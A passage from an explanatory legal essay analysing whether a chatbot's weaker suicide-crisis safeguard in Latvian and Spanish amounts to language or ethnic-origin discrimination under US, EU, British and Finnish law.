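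Under the law, limited English now matters only for notices, which must be reasonably accessible to people who speak little English. A rejected applicant should get an explanation they can understand, but the law doesn't require the tool to process their application as well as other people's. The law still doesn't cover chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for important decisions and a use policy forbids that use. Colorado has a separate chatbot safety law, HB 26-1263. The state published draft rules for both laws in October, and business groups want more time to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

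The replacement leaves older discrimination laws in force, though these rarely name language as a protected characteristic. Under these laws, courts can hold both the developer and the user of a tool liable in proportion to their fault, and neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

### Language as a protected characteristic

The main laws differ in whether they protect language itself and whether they cover effects that nobody intended.

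| Law | Relevant protected characteristic | Covers unintended effects? | Covers the standing example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's Non-discrimination Act | Language | Yes | Yes, if the vendor offers the chatbot in Finland |
| California's Unruh Act | Primary language | Generally no | Yes, for users in California |
| Title VI of the US Civil Rights Act | National origin | Not in private lawsuits | Only with federal funding |
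| EU Race Equality Directive | Ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
| Article 21 of the EU Charter | Language and ethnic origin | Yes | Rarely, because it mainly binds public bodies |

Finland's constitution also lists language separately from origin, as its Parliamentary Ombudsman notes. So does Kenya's, which the petitioners in the Facebook case rely on for their equality claim. Under such laws, the claimant doesn't have to prove that Spanish speakers form an ethnic group.

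### California's Unruh Act

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act entitles people to "full and equal" services in every kind of business, whatever their primary language. The legislature added primary language to the Act effective 2016. The Act also applies online. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that a person excluded by an online business's terms can sue without first signing up.

The same amendment added that nothing in the section requires a business to provide services or documents in a language other than English, unless another law does. The vendor could argue that because it doesn't have to offer Spanish, it doesn't have to make its Spanish service as good as its English one. A Spanish speaker could reply that the limit protects businesses from having to add languages, and that this vendor chose to add Spanish and then gave its Spanish-speaking customers a less safe service.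 Courts would have to choose between these readings. The vendor's fits the limit's wording better, because a reliable crisis referral in Spanish is itself a service in a language other than English, but the Spanish speaker's gives more effect to the words "full and equal".

Proving intent is a bigger obstacle. In *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors XIV* (1991), two women with low incomes challenged a landlord who accepted only tenants earning at least three times the rent. They argued that the rule excluded more women than men. The California Supreme Court held that claimants under the Unruh Act must prove intentional discrimination, not just an unequal effect. There is an exception for violations of federal disability law, but it doesn't cover language.

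A vendor that never tested its chatbot in Spanish has been careless, but it hasn't intentionally discriminated. A claimant would have a better argument if the vendor knew its safeguards were weaker in Spanish and didn't fix them, although knowing about an effect is different from intending it. The most useful evidence would be an internal decision to reserve a better safeguard for English speakers. With such evidence, even a small group of users would have a valuable claim, because the Act provides at least $4,000 for each violation.

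### American federal law after 2025

No federal statute generally forbids private companies from discriminating by language. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal funding. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court applied it to San Francisco schools that had given many Chinese-speaking pupils no help with English. In 2000 President Bill Clinton ordered federal agencies to ensure that the organisations they funded gave meaningful access to services to people with limited English.

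President Donald Trump revoked that order on 1 March 2025, when he made English the country's official language. In April he told agencies to avoid using disparate impact as far as possible, and in December the Justice Department removed it from its Title VI regulations. These changes matter because private individuals haven't been able to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since 2001, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Alabama's English-only driving test. They depended on federal agencies to act, which the agencies have largely stopped doing.

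The president can't repeal a statute, so intentional discrimination by organisations that receive federal money is still illegal. Workers can also still bring disparate impact claims over national origin, because Congress wrote that rule into employment law. Neither protection helps an ordinary chatbot user. Title VI would cover a hospital that takes federal money and gives the chatbot to its patients, but a patient who sued would have to prove that the discrimination was intentional.

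Even before 2025, courts often refused to treat language as national origin. In *Soberal-Perez v. Heckler* (1983), Spanish speakers complained that the government sent social security notices only in English. A federal appeals court said the government had distinguished between people who knew English and people who didn't, and that the second group included people of many national origins. The chatbot vendor could make the same argument, because its Spanish and Latvian users get the same poor result.

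### Ethnic origin in EU law

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits direct and indirect discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in services offered to the public, including those of private companies. It doesn't mention language. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union show how far a claimant can use the directive to challenge worse treatment based on language.

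*CHEZ* (2015) concerned a district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa where most residents were Roma. The electricity company had put the meters there on poles, six or seven metres above the ground, saying that people tampered with them. In other districts the meters were at about 1.7 metres. A shopkeeper who wasn't Roma complained that she couldn't read her meter. The court held that she could rely on the directive because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. It also held that a disadvantage needn't be especially serious to count, and named language as one of the things that make up ethnic origin.

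*Jyske Finans* (2017) is more helpful to the vendor. A Danish lender asked a Danish citizen for extra proof of identity because his driving licence showed he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina. It didn't ask this of people born in Denmark. The court found no discrimination by ethnic origin, because country of birth was only one of several factors that make up ethnic origin, and the rule affected everyone born outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries, not a particular ethnic group.

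The claimant in the standing example would therefore have a stronger claim on behalf of Latvians than on behalf of everyone who writes in a language other than English. The wider group is as mixed as the one in *Jyske Finans*, whereas most people who write in Latvian are ethnically Latvian and share much more than a language. The vendor would answer that Spanish speakers fare just as badly, so the disadvantage isn't specific to Latvians. But a practice can harm two groups at once, and also failing Spanish speakers shouldn't excuse the vendor. Spanish speakers would face the *Jyske Finans* objection unless they sued as a narrower group, such as people of Spanish ethnic origin.

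Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights lists language as a prohibited ground of discrimination, but the Charter binds only EU institutions, and member states when they carry out EU law. The EU Court of Justice has allowed people to use Article 21 against private organisations over religion, in an area that a directive already covered. No directive gives consumers a general right against language discrimination, so the court would have to go much further to allow an equivalent claim against a chatbot vendor. Article 21 could have more influence through regulation. The Digital Services Act requires very large services to assess risks to the Article 21 right to non-discrimination, so OpenAI can't limit that part of ChatGPT's assessment to ethnic origin. By contrast, the AI Act's rules on checking data for bias refer to discrimination that EU law already prohibits.

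### Choosing the comparison group

Where the law protects language, the claimant can simply compare people who send the same message in Latvian and in English, and the difference is 25 points. Where it protects only origin, the claimant has to compare people of different origins, and the gap is smaller because some of them write in English whatever their first language is.

Suppose that 90% of the chatbot's users of Latvian origin write in Latvian and the rest in English. Their referral rate is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 95 = 72.5%. Suppose also that 40% of its users of Mexican origin in California write in Spanish and the rest in English. Their rate is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 95 = 85%. The first group's rate is 22.5 points below the rate for users who write only in English, and the second group's is only 10 points below, although the chatbot is equally bad in Latvian and Spanish.

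In employment cases, American agencies have long used a rule of thumb that one group's success rate is suspicious if it is below four fifths of another's. The Latvian group's rate is 76% of the English rate, below that threshold, while the Mexican group's is 89%, above it. The rule doesn't apply to chatbots, but it illustrates how a real difference between languages can look acceptable when a court measures it by national origin.

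The choice of country also matters. In Latvia, a court that looked only at local users might find few who write in English. Many of the others write in Russian, a language in which the vendor doesn't market the chatbot and the safeguards may be even weaker. The Latvian claimant would then need the court to compare users across the vendor's whole market.

### Whether a less effective product counts as worse treatment

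The vendor will argue that it treats everyone identically, offering one chatbot with one set of rules, and that the software just handles some languages better. This is a good answer to a claim of direct discrimination. Sargeant and Magnusson explain that British law can treat a criterion as direct discrimination, even without hostile intent, if it corresponds exactly to a protected trait. Writing in Latvian doesn't correspond exactly to being Latvian, since a Latvian who writes in English gets the better safeguard and a foreigner who writes in Latvian gets the worse one.

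The same answer is weak against a claim of indirect discrimination, which is meant for neutral practices with unequal results. In British law the claimant doesn't have to explain why the practice disadvantages the group, or show that it disadvantages every member. In *CHEZ*, everyone received electricity, and the complaint was about a worse service in which customers couldn't read their meters, a less serious disadvantage than a missed crisis referral.

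Still, the argument is more convincing when it is confined to safety. A bookshop with few Latvian books doesn't discriminate against Latvians, and few people would say that a chatbot does because its Latvian poems are dull. A customer can see that a shop has few Latvian books and go elsewhere, but a chatbot's user can't see that a crisis safeguard is missing.

### Cost and scarce data as a justification

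Indirect discrimination is lawful if the company has a legitimate aim and uses proportionate means to achieve it. According to Sargeant and Magnusson, British courts ask whether the aim meets a real need, whether the means are appropriate and necessary, and whether a less discriminatory alternative is available. The courts then weigh the company's needs against the harm to the group.

Offering an affordable chatbot in several languages is clearly a legitimate aim. Saving money alone isn't a sufficient justification in British or EU law, but cost can affect which measures are reasonable. The vendor could argue that it released the Latvian version with the best safeguards it could build from the available text, and that waiting for English-level results would have left Latvians with no product. This would be a strong defence if native speakers had tested the chatbot and the vendor had tried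 the known ways of improving it.

In the running example, the vendor would have to explain why it didn't use cheaper alternatives. A shortage of Latvian text may explain why a classifier misses messages, but not why the vendor didn't permanently display a helpline number on the Latvian screen or disclose the gap. For Spanish, where text isn't scarce, the vendor would have little justification except cost.

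### Users who could switch to English

Many Latvian and Spanish speakers also know English, and American courts have counted this against people claiming discrimination. In *Garcia v. Gloor* (1980), a Texas lumber store dismissed a bilingual salesman for speaking Spanish at work. A federal appeals court ruled against him because he could easily have followed the store's English-only rule. On that reasoning, a bilingual user who writes to a chatbot in Latvian or Spanish instead of English has chosen the weaker safeguard.

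That conclusion doesn't follow if the user didn't know they had a choice. The salesman knew the rule, but the vendor hasn't told anyone that its safeguards are weaker in some languages.

The wording of the law can determine whether a bilingual person is protected. Colorado's repealed definition covered people with limited English, so it would not have covered a bilingual person fluent in English. California protects primary language, which a person keeps however well they speak English. In a case under the Race Equality Directive, the safest claimant is someone who speaks only Latvian.

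### The case for and against calling it discrimination

The best argument for calling the gap discrimination is that the vendor sought out Latvian customers, sold them a product under the same name as the English version, and gave them a crisis safeguard that fails six times as often. Almost everyone who bears that risk belongs to one ethnic group. Product liability law can compensate some of them after an injury, and consumer law may require only a notice. Discrimination law could require the vendor to improve the Latvian safeguard before anyone is hurt.

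However, nearly all language technology, including search engines, spellcheckers and speech recognition, works better in some languages than in others. If every such difference needed a legal justification, companies might offer fewer languages or make the English version worse to match the others. Calling an engineering failure discrimination may also suggest a prejudice that nobody at the company had.

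The objections are convincing for the general quality of a chatbot's answers, but much less so for a safeguard against suicide, where a modest effort could have reduced the gap. In a country such as Finland, which bans discrimination based on language and doesn't require intent, Spanish speakers would have the strongest claim. They wouldn't need to prove a shared ethnic origin, and the vendor couldn't blame the weaker safeguard on a lack of data.
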